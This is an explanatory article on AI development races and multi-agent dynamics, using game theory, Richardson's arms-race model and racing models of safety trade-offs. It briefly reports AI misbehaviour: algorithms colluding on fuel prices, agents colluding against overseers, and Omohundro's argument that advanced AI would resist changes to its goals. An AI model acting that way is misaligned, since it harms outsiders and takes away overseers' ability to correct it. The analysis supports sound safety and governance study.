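# Competition and cooperation among advanced AI systems, and whether individually stable actors end up in races

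## What competition, cooperation and a race mean here

Competition and cooperation among advanced AI systems is a topic in AI safety and governance. It concerns what happens when several capable actors pursue their own ends and each one's result depends on what the others do. Some of these actors are developers, the companies and states that build advanced AI. The others are agents, AI systems that pursue a task over many steps with some autonomy, usually for a person or organisation called their principal. The central question is whether actors that look sensible and well behaved individually can still end up in a race or conflict with each other.

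Suppose two companies with similar technology both want their AI to be safe and would gladly spend another half-year testing the next model. Each knows that the other might not wait. If only one waits, it loses customers and influence, and the less tested model reaches the public anyway. So both cut the testing short, even though neither has changed its mind about safety or made an obvious mistake. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that share a disaster risk. They describe this same obstacle to slowing down, that each firm may expect its rival to press ahead, but they also point out that rivalry can produce restraint, since the disaster would ruin both firms. Which of these happens depends on details missing from the example above, such as the size of the prize and the likelihood of the disaster.

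By late 2026 the AI industry closely resembled this story. AI coding agents now do much of the engineering behind new AI, which Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, see as the possible early stages of a feedback loop in which AI speeds up its own improvement. Such a loop would make even a short lead valuable. Leads are currently short; Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, puts the gap between American frontier companies at a few months, according to the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 in *刚刚，Claude 宣布推迟新模型训练，ChatGPT 也开始劝大家别卷了* (2026). Company leaders have called for limits, and Anthropic has delayed training its next model, as Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026), but the companies have no binding common limit on how fast they develop AI. Six of them signed the White House Accord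 on Super Intelligence in September, which provides for safety controls and audits but does not limit speed, as Gan (2026) notes in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Talk of competition between states is blunter, and Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They think that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and that the United States could provoke the race it fears.

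Competition and cooperation arise at two levels. Developers building AI decide how fast to train, how long to test and whether to keep an agreement. Once deployed, agents trade, negotiate or draw on a shared resource for different principals. Conclusions about one level do not automatically apply to the other. A treaty between states would not stop two pricing programs that have learned to keep petrol expensive, and two perfectly cooperative agents would not stop their developers from rushing. But the levels do affect each other. A developer in a hurry releases less thoroughly tested agents. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, also report that the US defence department has been evaluating language models for military planning, so agents may one day conduct part of the rivalry between the states that deploy them.

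### What an actor tries to maximise

"Competitive" can mean trying to do well or trying to do better than somebody else. *Wherefore art thou competitors?* (Liu, Stivers and colleagues, 2024) describes a choice that psychologists use to separate these two aims. A person picks one of three ways to divide points between themselves and another person. The names below are added for convenience.

| Option | Self | Other | Total | Self minus other |
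|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 480 | 480 | 960 | 0 |
| Gain | 540 | 280 | 820 | 260 |
| Beat | 480 | 80 | 560 | 400 |

Someone who wants the largest total picks Share, someone who wants the most points for themselves picks Gain, and someone who wants the biggest lead picks Beat. Compared with Share, Beat gives the chooser no more points and gives the other person 400 fewer.

Suppose two developers each make this choice, and each receives what it keeps plus what its rival hands over. If both maximise the total, each ends with 480 + 480 = 960. If both maximise their own points, each ends with 540 + 280 = 820. If both try to maximise their lead over the other, each ends with 480 + 80 = 560, and they tie, so neither gets a lead. The developers and their options are the same in all three cases, so the results differ only because their aims do.

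Competitive optimisation means that each actor improves its own result, or its rank against rivals, without considering how this harms the others. Gain and Beat are both competitive in this sense. Cooperative optimisation means that the actors choose based on their joint result, through shared goals, agreements or rules. Even two selfish developers are optimising cooperatively if they sign an enforceable contract to play Share.

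Actors who care only about rank have the least room to make a deal. *Pure Saddle Points and Symmetric Relative Payoff Games*, a 2010 game theory paper, explains why. If each player in a symmetric two-player game cares only about the difference between their own payoff and the other's, the game becomes zero-sum. One player's gain is then the other's equal loss, so no agreement can leave both better off. Pure rank-seekers are a minority among people. Liu and colleagues cite typical shares of 5–10 percent, compared with 20–30 percent who maximise their own points and 50–60 percent who favour the joint result. These figures are only mildly reassuring about companies, because a market that pays mostly for first place can make a developer that cares only about profit behave like a rank-seeker.

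### Five games

A strategy is dominant if it is best whatever the other actor does. For a developer that wants the most points, Gain is dominant because it yields 60 more than either alternative, whatever the rival chooses. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no actor gains by changing its own choice alone. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather sit together than apart. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium, even though one friend would prefer the other shop. An equilibrium is therefore stable but not necessarily good. A Pareto improvement is a change that helps someone and hurts no one. When both developers play Gain, they are in equilibrium, but a joint move to Share would raise each developer's score from 820 to 960.

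In the tables that follow, developers A and B choose between careful and fast development. Each cell gives A's payoff, then B's. How the payoffs rank matters more than their size.

In the prisoner's dilemma, fast is dominant for both, and both end up with 2 where they could have had 3.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B careful | B fast |
|---|---|---|
| A careful | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A fast | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

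The numbers come from *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025). The paper uses them to set out a view it rejects, that states serve their own interest by racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches the best humans at every cognitive task. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a collection of test scenarios for language models, presents another AI case as a prisoner's dilemma, in which two rival states decide whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons.

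Swapping the payoffs of 3 and 4 turns the game into a stag hunt. An AI example is an expensive safety test that each developer would adopt if the other did.

| Stag hunt | B careful | B fast |
|---|---|---|
| A careful | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A fast | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Now there are two equilibria, one in which both developers are careful and one in which both go fast, and the obstacle to the careful one is a lack of trust. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) compare expected payoffs in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. If A thinks B will be careful with probability *p*, A's expected payoff is 4*p* from being careful and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) from going fast, so being careful is better only when *p* exceeds two thirds. A developer that thinks its rival will probably be careful, with a probability of 60 percent for example, should still go fast.

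Chicken is named after the contest in which two drivers head straight at each other. An AI example is two states that each threaten to put AI in charge of weapons unless the other backs down.

| Chicken | B careful | B fast |
|---|---|---|
| A careful | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| A fast | 4, 2 | 0, 0 |

The worst outcome here is for both actors to press on. In each equilibrium where neither actor randomises, one yields and the other presses on, and both would prefer to be the one that presses on.

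Harmony has no dilemma in it, since care is dominant and also best for both.

| Harmony | B careful | B fast |
|---|---|---|
| A careful | 4, 4 | 2, 3 |
| A fast | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |

Roussel and colleagues use "Safe Harmony" for the case in which each state expects so much damage from uncontrolled superintelligence that it pauses even if its rival does not.

Deadlock is the reverse. Speed is dominant, and both actors prefer a world in which both are fast.

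| Deadlock | B careful | B fast |
|---|---|---|
| A careful | 1, 1 | 0.6, 2.4 |
| A fast | 2.4, 0.6 | 2, 2 |

These are the payoffs for a single round of a laboratory AI race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). Over the whole race, unsafe rounds build up a risk of losing everything. Two players who are always safe expect 59 points each, while two who are always unsafe expect 68 points each, multiplied by the chance of escaping that loss. Always playing unsafe is therefore better for both players only if the risk is below about 13 percent. Above that, both end up worse off than if they had always played safe, even though the unsafe choice is tempting in each round.

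Real situations rarely come with a payoff table. Cobben and colleagues had a language model match the entries in a large repository of AI risks to six standard games. It classed 604 of 1,612 entries as involving strategic interaction between several actors, and matched each of those to three games on average. Calling AI development a prisoner's dilemma is therefore a claim about payoffs that needs an argument. The tables also treat the two sides as equals. In one case that Roussel and colleagues work out, the leader prefers to pause while the laggard sees a chance to overtake, which a symmetric table cannot represent.

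### When rivalry becomes a race

In a race, each actor goes faster because others do or may, reducing safety in a way all would prefer to avoid. A developer that hurries only out of impatience may be reckless, but it is not racing. Two firms that push each other to go faster without adding danger are ordinary competitors, and their customers benefit. Askell and colleagues make the same point with price wars, which benefit buyers even though sellers hate them. A pure deadlock is not a race either, because neither side would prefer that both go slower.

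Askell and colleagues also describe how a race starts. If first place pays more than second, and second more than third, a company that moves money from safety work to speed improves its expected rank and worsens everyone else's. The others then do the same to recover. The companies may finish in much the same order as before, with riskier products, and the process can continue until winning is barely worth having. Drug companies also value an early launch, but their industry has not followed this pattern. Askell and colleagues argue that the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market pressure make an unsafe drug costly to its maker. Those pressures are weaker for AI because buyers can hardly judge how safe a complex model is, and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it.

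Gan separates two forces in this process. One is the contest, in which each company improves its odds of winning the prize by arriving earlier. The other is what Gan calls the hazard externality, which means that each company bears only part of the danger its speed adds. Gan's model covers the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three racing companies get through it in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule chosen for their joint benefit. These figures are not forecasts, because the inputs are assumptions, including a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. The model's logic is more useful. If every company published its findings immediately, none could get ahead and each would bear all the risk its research added. In the model, the companies then slow to the coordinated pace without any rule.

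Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a race needs a finish line. They say there is no GDP race because GDP has no goal state, whereas AGI might bring a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough for world domination. Askell and colleagues allow for perpetual races, in which companies compete just to stay ahead. The broader definition is more useful for safety questions, because the pressure to skip tests exists with or without a finish line. But the finish line affects the stakes, because without one a loser can catch up later.

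Developers can end a race and still compete. They can agree on a testing standard, for example, and keep competing for customers, much as rival airlines do. Not every harmful competitive dynamic threatens humanity. AI Impacts' wiki page *Arguments for AI x-risk from destructive multi-agent dynamics* gives the example of a company that would switch to a safer pesticide but would lose its business to a seller who did not. The page then raises two objections to the fear that such dynamics could cause an existential catastrophe. Its contributors know of no case in which competitive pressure led to anything that bad, and advanced AI might ease the pressure as well as worsen it.

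### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort failures among agents by whether the agents' goals agree and whether anyone wants them to cooperate.

Miscoordination is failure among agents that share a goal. In one experiment, a language model trained on American driving rules pulled right for emergency vehicles and another, trained on Indian rules, pulled left. Either convention works well if everyone follows it, but together the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training.

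Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" broadly, for any outcome among agents with partly overlapping goals that leaves a Pareto improvement unused. This includes war, but also nonviolent outcomes such as the fast–fast outcome of the prisoner's dilemma. Their examples include GovSim, a set of simulations in which language-model agents share a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54 percent of cases.

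Collusion is undesirable cooperation between agents at the expense of outsiders or of the people entitled to oversee those agents. German petrol stations began to adopt price-setting algorithms widely in 2017, and adoption raised margins by 28 percent in markets with two sellers.

Progress in AI should help with the first of these problems, since agents that communicate better will coordinate better. Hammond and colleagues warn that conflict and collusion may get worse as agents become more capable, because in those cases the agents' objectives work against the outcome people want. Making each agent faithful to its principal does not solve this. If two principals are in conflict, their faithful agents will continue that conflict for them, perhaps faster than either principal could.

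## What it means for one actor to be stable, and why this may not carry over to the group

Someone who calls an AI developer or an AI agent stable may mean any of five things: its behaviour settles down, it has no reason to change course, it will not leave its alliance, its goals do not drift, or it does what its principal wants. An actor can have one of these properties and lack the others. An agent whose goals never drift may ignore its principal, and a perfectly obedient one may belong to an alliance that is about to break up. All five properties describe a single actor, so it is easy to infer too much from them about what several actors will do together.

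### Five senses of stability

An actor is dynamically stable if it settles when left alone. For example, suppose a developer with no rivals normally spends a steady amount on chips. A windfall raises its spending for a year, then rising costs pull it back to the usual level. Several developers like this will also settle if they ignore each other. If they react to each other, each one's spending disturbs the rest, and we cannot tell from how each behaves alone whether the disturbances will die out or build up.

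A set of choices is strategically stable here if it is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no actor gains by changing its own choice alone. Stability is a property of the whole set, even though we check it one actor at a time. In the stag hunt, for example, going fast is a developer's best choice if its rival goes fast, but a mistake if its rival is careful. No actor will leave a stable arrangement on its own, but the arrangement may still be bad, as when both developers go fast in the prisoner's dilemma, and actors who start elsewhere may never reach it.

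Developers can also form groups, for instance to test each other's models. Economists study these as hedonic games, in which each player cares only about who else is in its own group. Bogomolnaia and Jackson (2002), in *The Stability of Hedonic Coalition Structures*, call a division into groups individually stable if no player can gain by joining another group without hurting that group's members. The idea goes back to *Hedonic Coalitions* (1980), in which Drèze and Greenberg asked when a person has both the incentive and the opportunity to switch groups. Because the members of the receiving group in effect hold a veto, a division can be stable even if a developer would rather be in another group.

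Individually stable arrangements can leave everyone worse off than they need to be. Suppose three developers each get 1 if they stand alone. In a pact of two, each member gets 0, because it tests more slowly and is still exposed to an accident at the third company. In a pact of all three, each gets 3. If all stand alone, the arrangement is individually stable because none gains by joining one other. All would do better in the three-way pact, but no developer can create it by moving alone. Money may be part of the solution, since Drèze and Greenberg found that groups may have to make transfers to one another before the overall result is Pareto optimal, meaning that nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off.

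Individual stability also gives no veto to outsiders or to the members a departing developer leaves behind, though the move affects them too. Players in a hedonic game care only about their own group, so the framework is a poor fit for two blocs racing each other, where each bloc's result depends heavily on what the other does.

Goal stability matters for AI systems that can change their own software. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argued that almost any sufficiently advanced system would protect its goals from modification, because its future versions will act on whatever goals they have, and a changed goal usually looks disastrous by the standards of the present one. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) illustrated the same argument with a book-loving agent that a malicious arsonist persuades to burn books. The argument applies only to a system that foresees what a change would do and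 judges it by its current goals.

Stable goals make an agent more predictable, but not easier for others to coexist with. Omohundro expects almost every goal to create a demand for space, time, energy and matter, so two agents with stable but very different goals can still want the same resources. They may not fight over them, however. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argues that the likelihood of AI aggression against humanity depends on how much an AI expects to gain from cooperation compared with conflict. An AI that could plausibly lose has less reason to start a fight, even if it is indifferent to people.

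Rivals can even give an agent a reason to change its goals, an exception Omohundro credits to Shulman. The agent may benefit from adding a wish to punish anyone who harms it, however much it harms itself in doing so, and then showing its new goals to its rivals. This makes the threat believable and may deter them. But if two rivals both do this and one accidentally harms the other, the injured agent will retaliate even if this does itself more harm than its original goals would have allowed.

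Omohundro also observes that a whole is often irrational because its parts conflict, even though each is rational. An irrational traveller in the talk prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and so keeps driving in circles. Three agents with consistent preferences can produce the same circular preferences by majority vote, which is known as Condorcet's paradox. Suppose they rank the cities Memphis, New York, Chicago; New York, Chicago, Memphis; and Chicago, Memphis, New York. Then two of the three prefer Memphis to New York, two prefer New York to Chicago, and two prefer Chicago to Memphis.

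Finally, an agent is aligned with its principal if it pursues what the principal wants. Such an agent has no agenda of its own, but its principal may still be in conflict with other principals. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (2024) shows mathematically that even if every principal controls its agent perfectly, a game's only Nash equilibrium can fall short of the principals' best joint result by an arbitrarily large amount.

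A prisoner's dilemma shows why stability may not carry over from one actor to the group. Two principals each have an agent, and each principal gets 100 points if both agents hold back and 1 if both press on. If only one agent presses on, its principal gets 101 and the other gets nothing. Pressing on earns an agent's principal one extra point whatever the other agent does, so two faithful agents both press on, and their principals get 2 points between them instead of 200. Replacing 100 and 101 with 1,000 and 1,001 makes the loss about ten times as large, though the agents are just as faithful. Giving the agents similar preferences helps but is not always enough. According to *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, they also need the ability to work together.

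Experiments with language models also suggest that aligned agents may not form an aligned group. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* that alignment "does not compose by default". However, *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out that such studies have not established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with.

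### Richardson's arms race model

Of the five senses, dynamic stability has the clearest mathematics for extending the analysis from one actor to several. The physicist Lewis Fry Richardson began writing equations for the causes of war while serving in an ambulance unit during the First World War. His arms race model reached a wide audience only in 1960, after his death. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, counts it as one of the two main tools for understanding arms races, along with game theory, especially the prisoner's dilemma.

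Let *x* be the arms of country A and *y* the arms of country B, and let *x*′ and *y*′ be the rates at which they change. Richardson's equations are

*x*′ = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

*y*′ = *lx* − *by* + *h*

The coefficients *k* and *l* measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms. Richardson called *a* and *b* fatigue, because a country that already has many arms finds it harder to add more. The constants *g* and *h* are grievances, which push a country to arm regardless of how many arms its rival has. In an AI race, *x* and *y* could be the speeds of two developers, and *g* and *h* the reasons each would have to move fast even without a rival, such as impatient customers.

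Suppose B has no arms and never acquires any. Then *x*′ = *g* − *ax*, which is positive when *x* is below *g*/*a* and negative when *x* is above it, so A's arms settle at *g*/*a*. If B's arms stay fixed at some other level *y*, A's arms settle at (*ky* + *g*)/*a*. The same holds for B when A's arms are fixed, with the corresponding constants. Both countries are therefore dynamically stable when alone, as long as *a* and *b* are positive.

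When both are free to react, an equilibrium requires both rates of change to be zero:

*ax* = *ky* + *g* and *by* = *lx* + *h*

From the equation for B, *y* = (*lx* + *h*)/*b*. Putting this into the equation for A and multiplying by *b* gives *abx* = *klx* + *kh* + *bg*, and therefore

*x*\* = (*bg* + *kh*)/(*ab* − *kl*)

The same steps give *y*\* = (*ah* + *lg*)/(*ab* − *kl*).

An equilibrium is of little interest if the countries never approach it. To see whether they do, let *u* and *v* be the distances of *x* and *y* from their equilibrium levels. The grievances cancel, leaving *u*′ = *kv* − *au* and *v*′ = *lu* − *bv*. Now look for deviations that grow or shrink at a constant rate *r*, so that *u*′ = *ru* and *v*′ = *rv*. This requires (*r* + *a*)*u* = *kv* and (*r* + *b*)*v* = *lu*. Multiplying these together gives (*r* + *a*)(*r* + *b*) = *kl*, or

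*r*² + (*a* + *b*)*r* + (*ab* − *kl*) = 0

The two solutions add up to −(*a* + *b*), which is negative, and their product is *ab* − *kl*. The pair settles only if *ab* exceeds *kl*, in which case both solutions are negative and every deviation dies out. If *kl* exceeds *ab*, one solution is positive and deviations grow exponentially.

For example, if *a* = *b* = *g* = *h* = 1 and both countries react equally strongly (*k* = *l*), the equilibrium level is 1/(1 − *k*). The table shows each country's arms when both start with none.

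| *k* = *l* | At time 10 | At time 20 | At time 50 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 6.3 | 8.6 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1.1 | 17.2 | 63.9 | 1,474 | no limit |

In every row, a country facing an unarmed rival would settle at 1. With *k* at 0.9 the pair is still stable, but each country ends up with ten times the arms it would have chosen alone. With *k* at 1.1 the formula gives an equilibrium of −10, which no country can reach, and both countries' arms grow without limit. At time 1, though, the last two rows are still close, with each country at 0.95 when *k* is 0.9 and 1.05 when *k* is 1.1, so an early observer could hardly tell whether the race would level off.

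The grievances *g* and *h* affect how many arms each country holds, but not whether those arms settle at a resting level. Halving both when *k* is 0.9 halves the resting level, from 10 to 5. When *k* is 1.1, halving them halves each country's arms at every date in the table, but the arms still grow without limit.

Adding countries makes instability easier to reach. Smith notes that among three countries, each pair can be stable while the three together are not. Britain's naval policy before the First World War, which Smith mentions, shows how this could happen. Britain wanted a fleet as large as the next two navies combined, so it would answer an extra ship in either navy with one of its own. Suppose each rival answers an extra British ship with 0.6 of a ship (an invented figure) and ignores the other rival. With only one rival, the buildup would die out, because an extra British ship leads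 to 0.6 rival ships, which lead to 0.6 British ships, then 0.36, and so on. With both rivals, an extra British ship leads to 1.2 rival ships, which lead to 1.2 British ships, then 1.44, and the buildup never stops.

### Best responses and the small-gain theorem

Counting ships in this way also explains the condition *ab* > *kl*. For any given *y*, A moves toward the level (*ky* + *g*)/*a*, so A adds *k*/*a* units for each unit B adds. Likewise, B adds *l*/*b* units for each unit A adds. One extra unit from A therefore leads A to add another *q* = (*k*/*a*)(*l*/*b*) units, then *q*², then *q*³. The total stays finite only if *q* is below 1, which is the same as *ab* > *kl*. If the level each country moves toward is also its best response to the other, the resting point of Richardson's equations is a Nash equilibrium.

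*Nash Equilibrium and Robust Stability in Dynamic Games* (Karafyllis, Jiang and Athanasiou, 2010) proves a result of this kind for a wide class of games. In its main example, firms choose how much to produce. With two firms, the Nash equilibrium is stable if *R*₁*R*₂ < 1, where *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the absolute slopes of the firms' best-response curves. This holds whether the firms adjust in steps or continuously, and however they forecast each other, provided that no firm expects a rival to stray further from equilibrium than it recently has. The condition is stricter with more firms. Three identical firms need slopes smaller than 1/2, and four need slopes smaller than 1/3.

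In the simplest version of this example, known as Cournot competition, production costs nothing and the price is 12 minus total output. A firm's best response is then half of what remains after subtracting its rivals' output from 12, so the slope of its response has size 1/2. Puu (2008) recounts an argument, which the economist Palander presented in part in 1936, that the equilibrium is unstable with more than three such firms and that exactly three will oscillate for ever. The table shows what happens if every firm switches to its best response to the others' last output.

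| Firms | Equilibrium output of each | Output of each, round by round |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 6, 3, 4.5, 3.75, closing in on 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 4, 2, 4, 2, and so on for ever |
| 4 | 2.4 | 3, 1.5, 3.75, 0.4, 5.4, then 0 and 6 in turn |

At the equilibrium in each row, no firm gains if it alone changes its output. But four firms that start slightly away from the equilibrium move further away from it, so strategic stability does not guarantee dynamic stability.

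Caution would help these firms, because they overshoot by all cutting output together and then all raising it together. If each moves only halfway to its best response, four firms that start at 3 go to 2.25, then 2.44, and on towards 2.4. This kind of caution helps Richardson's countries much less, because an increase by one side gives the other a reason to increase too. With *k* = *l* = 1.1, countries that adjust at half the speed still reach any given level of arms, but take twice as long.

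Engineers call the underlying principle the small-gain theorem. A microphone and a loudspeaker each work well separately, but they howl when they are close together and the volume is turned up, because each trip round the loop makes the sound louder. *An ISS Small-Gain Theorem for General Networks* (Dashkovskiy, Rüffer and Wirth, 2005) extends the theorem from two components to any number. Each component is input-to-state stable (ISS), which means that it settles if nothing disturbs it, and that a limited disturbance pushes it only a limited distance in the long run. A component's gain is the most that a disturbance of a given size can push it.

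Two components with proportional gains γ₁₂ and γ₂₁ form a stable pair if γ₁₂γ₂₁ < 1. For Richardson's countries the gains are *k*/*a* and *l*/*b*, which again gives *ab* > *kl*. In a larger network, the gains form a matrix whose spectral radius, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, must be below 1. This means that a disturbance must fade to nothing as it passes repeatedly around the network.

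The theorem implies that a one-way chain, in which A affects B and B affects C, is stable however strong the links are, because nothing feeds back to A. For example, a developer that copies its rival's every move cannot set off a runaway race if the rival ignores it.

Dashkovskiy and colleagues also give an example of a loop that only looks safe. Each of its two components always returns a little less than it receives, but the gap shrinks toward zero as the disturbance grows. A constant outside push of 0.034 can hold both components at 5, and a push of only 0.0005 can hold them at 10. Two developers that almost match each other's large moves would have the same weakness, even if they respond mildly to small ones.

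A group can fail the small-gain test and still settle, as the cautious Cournot firms do. In Richardson's model, however, every reaction pushes in the same direction, so a loop gain above 1 produces a runaway. The number of rivals matters less than it seems to if developers watch only the front-runner. Under Karafyllis and colleagues' general theorem, any number of actors will settle if each reacts only to its largest rival and matches only part of that rival's change. Britain's policy was more dangerous because it responded to two rivals combined.

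### How far to trust Richardson's equations

An obvious objection to Richardson's model is that nobody in it chooses anything. The coefficients are fixed from the start, so a country with *k* = 1.1 keeps reacting at that strength even as its arms budget consumes the economy. Richardson acknowledged this, describing the equations as "what people would do if they did not stop to think". Real governments and companies sometimes do stop to think. A developer that saw a runaway race coming might react less strongly or offer its rival a deal, and the equations can't represent either response.

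Richardson's equations can describe deliberate choices, at least in some settings. Smith cites a 1975 paper by the economist Michael Intriligator, who derived equations of this type from the best strategies of two sides in a nuclear war. But in 1999 Brito and Intriligator argued that the equations stop fitting when a military technology has increasing returns, meaning that each addition to a large stock is worth more than the last. There may then be several equilibria, and arms control might move both sides from one with high arms levels to one with low levels. This matters for AI if AI is starting to speed up its own improvement, as Rendall and colleagues think possible, because the equations assume straight-line reactions, which don't suit an advantage that grows with its own size.

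The historical evidence is weak as well. Richardson looked at military spending by the two alliances between 1908 and 1914, found exponential growth and took this as support for the action–reaction account. But Smith points out that even if neither side was reacting to the other, the same growth could have come from the military industry lobbying in each country, or from a shared response to a third country. Dieter Senghaas, a peace researcher, went further and called the action–reaction account "at least highly dubious, if not completely false", because he thought national armaments policies had their own internal momentum.

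Statisticians who tried to estimate the coefficients had to decide what counts as arms, which exchange rates to use and how long a country takes to react. With so many choices, a researcher can keep adjusting the model until it confirms what they already believed. Even the meaning of *a* is unclear. It could be fatigue, the speed at which a country approaches its target or the inertia of its bureaucracy. Most surveys of the field, including one that Smith co-wrote, find only limited evidence of stable equations of this type. India and Pakistan seemed to fit one from 1962 to 1997, but the relationship seems to have broken down around the time both acquired nuclear weapons.

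The same caution applies to charts of AI spending. If two companies' training budgets both double every year, they may be reacting to each other, or both may be responding to cheaper chips and eager customers. A better test would be whether news of a rival's plans makes a company speed up more than it otherwise would have. Without estimates of that effect, nobody can say which row of the table an AI race belongs in. The mathematical point does not depend on these estimates, because the countries in the table are equally stable when alone and only the strength of their reactions determines whether a pair settles.

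### Runaways and traps

Races come in two forms. In a runaway, such as Richardson's model with *k* = 1.1, the interaction is unstable. Each actor's increase brings a larger increase from the others, and the pace keeps rising until something outside the process stops it. In a trap, such as the prisoner's dilemma, the interaction is stable but the result is bad. The actors settle at a pace they would all like to lower, and none gains by slowing down alone.

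The prisoner's dilemma passes the small-gain test with a loop gain of zero, the lowest possible. Going fast is each developer's dominant strategy, so its best response stays the same whether its rival speeds up or slows down. The rival's existence still matters, because without a rival the developer would have nobody to lose to. A steady pace is therefore not evidence that developers have avoided a race.

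Traps can also occur when actors react to each other. In the row with *k* = 0.9, for example, each country's loss could be half the square of the gap between its arms and its best response, plus its rival's arms. At the equilibrium, the gap is zero and the rival has 10, so each country loses 10. If both kept to 1, the level each would choose if its rival had no arms, each would lose only 1.4. But either country could then reduce its loss by 0.4 by moving alone to 1.9. The pair is dynamically and strategically stable at 10, even though both countries would be far better off at 1.

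The two forms respond differently to restraint by one side. In the runaway with *k* = *l* = 1.1, if A alone lowers its reaction to 0.5, the product *kl* falls to 0.55 and the pair settles with A at 3.3 and B at 4.7, even though B has not changed its policy. If A lowers its reaction only to 0.9, the pair is barely stable and settles with A at 190 and B at 210. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a developer that slows down alone ends up worse off, and its rival carries on as before. Changing that outcome requires different payoffs, a binding agreement or a future in which restraint now earns restraint later. In the stag hunt, it would be enough for each side to be confident enough that the other will be careful.

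A runaway can also end with both countries stuck at a high level of arms. No country can arm without limit, so suppose that neither country in the 1.1 row can afford more than 100. Both climb to 100 and stay there, though each wants 111. If they agree to cut to 50 but keep reacting as before, each soon wants 56, and they climb back to 100.

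## Whether the race between developers is a prisoner's dilemma

People who call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma make assumptions about how much winning is worth, how bad a disaster would be, and how likely one is. Nobody has measured these quantities, and under other assumptions the same race is a stag hunt.

### A race in which safety costs speed

Most later work on AI races starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each developer has a capability *c*, representing its talent and resources, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a developer down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the developer with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's safety level is also its chance of avoiding disaster, so a winner with *s* = 0.6 has a 40 percent chance of causing one.

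Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a developer gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity toward the rival. A developer with *e* = 0 does not mind who wins, and one with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all capabilities are public and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can win only by cutting its own safety below *s* − *D*. Winning that way is worth just under *s* − *D*, while staying behind is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The runner-up is indifferent when

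*s* − *D* = (1 − *e*)*s*, and therefore *s* = *D*/*e*

The leader wants as much safety as possible without losing, so it chooses *D*/*e*, or full safety if *D* is at least as large as *e*. If it chose more than *D*/*e*, the runner-up would gain by overtaking it. The runner-up has to stay close behind for this to be an equilibrium, because otherwise the leader could raise its safety and still win.

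For example, if the lead is 0.3 and enmity is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6 and accepts a 40 percent risk of disaster. The runner-up could win by cutting its safety to 0.3, but that is worth no more than the 0.3 it gets by staying behind (0.5 × 0.6). If the leader had chosen 0.8, the runner-up could have won with a safety level of almost 0.5, which is worth more than the 0.4 it would get by staying behind. With a lead of only 0.1, the leader would have to accept an 80 percent risk.

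Armstrong and colleagues also average the disaster risk over all possible capabilities. The table shows the results of their formulas for capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2.

| Developers | Enmity | Risk if no capabilities are known | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if all are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
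| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, more enmity and more developers both raise the risk. More information about capabilities also raises it, which surprised the researchers. A developer that knows nothing about capabilities picks one safety level for every situation, and cutting safety slightly would win it only the few races it would otherwise narrowly lose. A leader that can see a close rival knows that it has to take risks to stay ahead.

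Two of these effects can reverse. If capabilities range up to 4, enmity is 0.5 and each developer knows only its own capability, going from two developers to five lowers the risk slightly, from 4.7 to 4.0 percent. Only weak developers take risks in that case, and a weak developer seldom wins in a large field. When capability matters little and enmity is low, making capabilities public can be safer than keeping them private. With two developers, capabilities up to 0.5 and enmity of 0.25, the risk is 42 percent if capabilities are public and 73 percent if each developer knows only its own.

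Sharing the prize has the same effect as lowering enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a pledge by every developer to give away part of any enormous profits. Suppose that in the example above both developers pledge half the prize to causes they value at 0.6 of a win. Effective enmity falls from 0.5 to about 0.31, and the leader's safety rises from 0.6 to 0.96. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.6 to 0.77, and the runner-up's from 0.3 to 0.53. These gains depend on both developers believing that the winner would honour its pledge despite its new power.

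### The disaster risk at which the game changes

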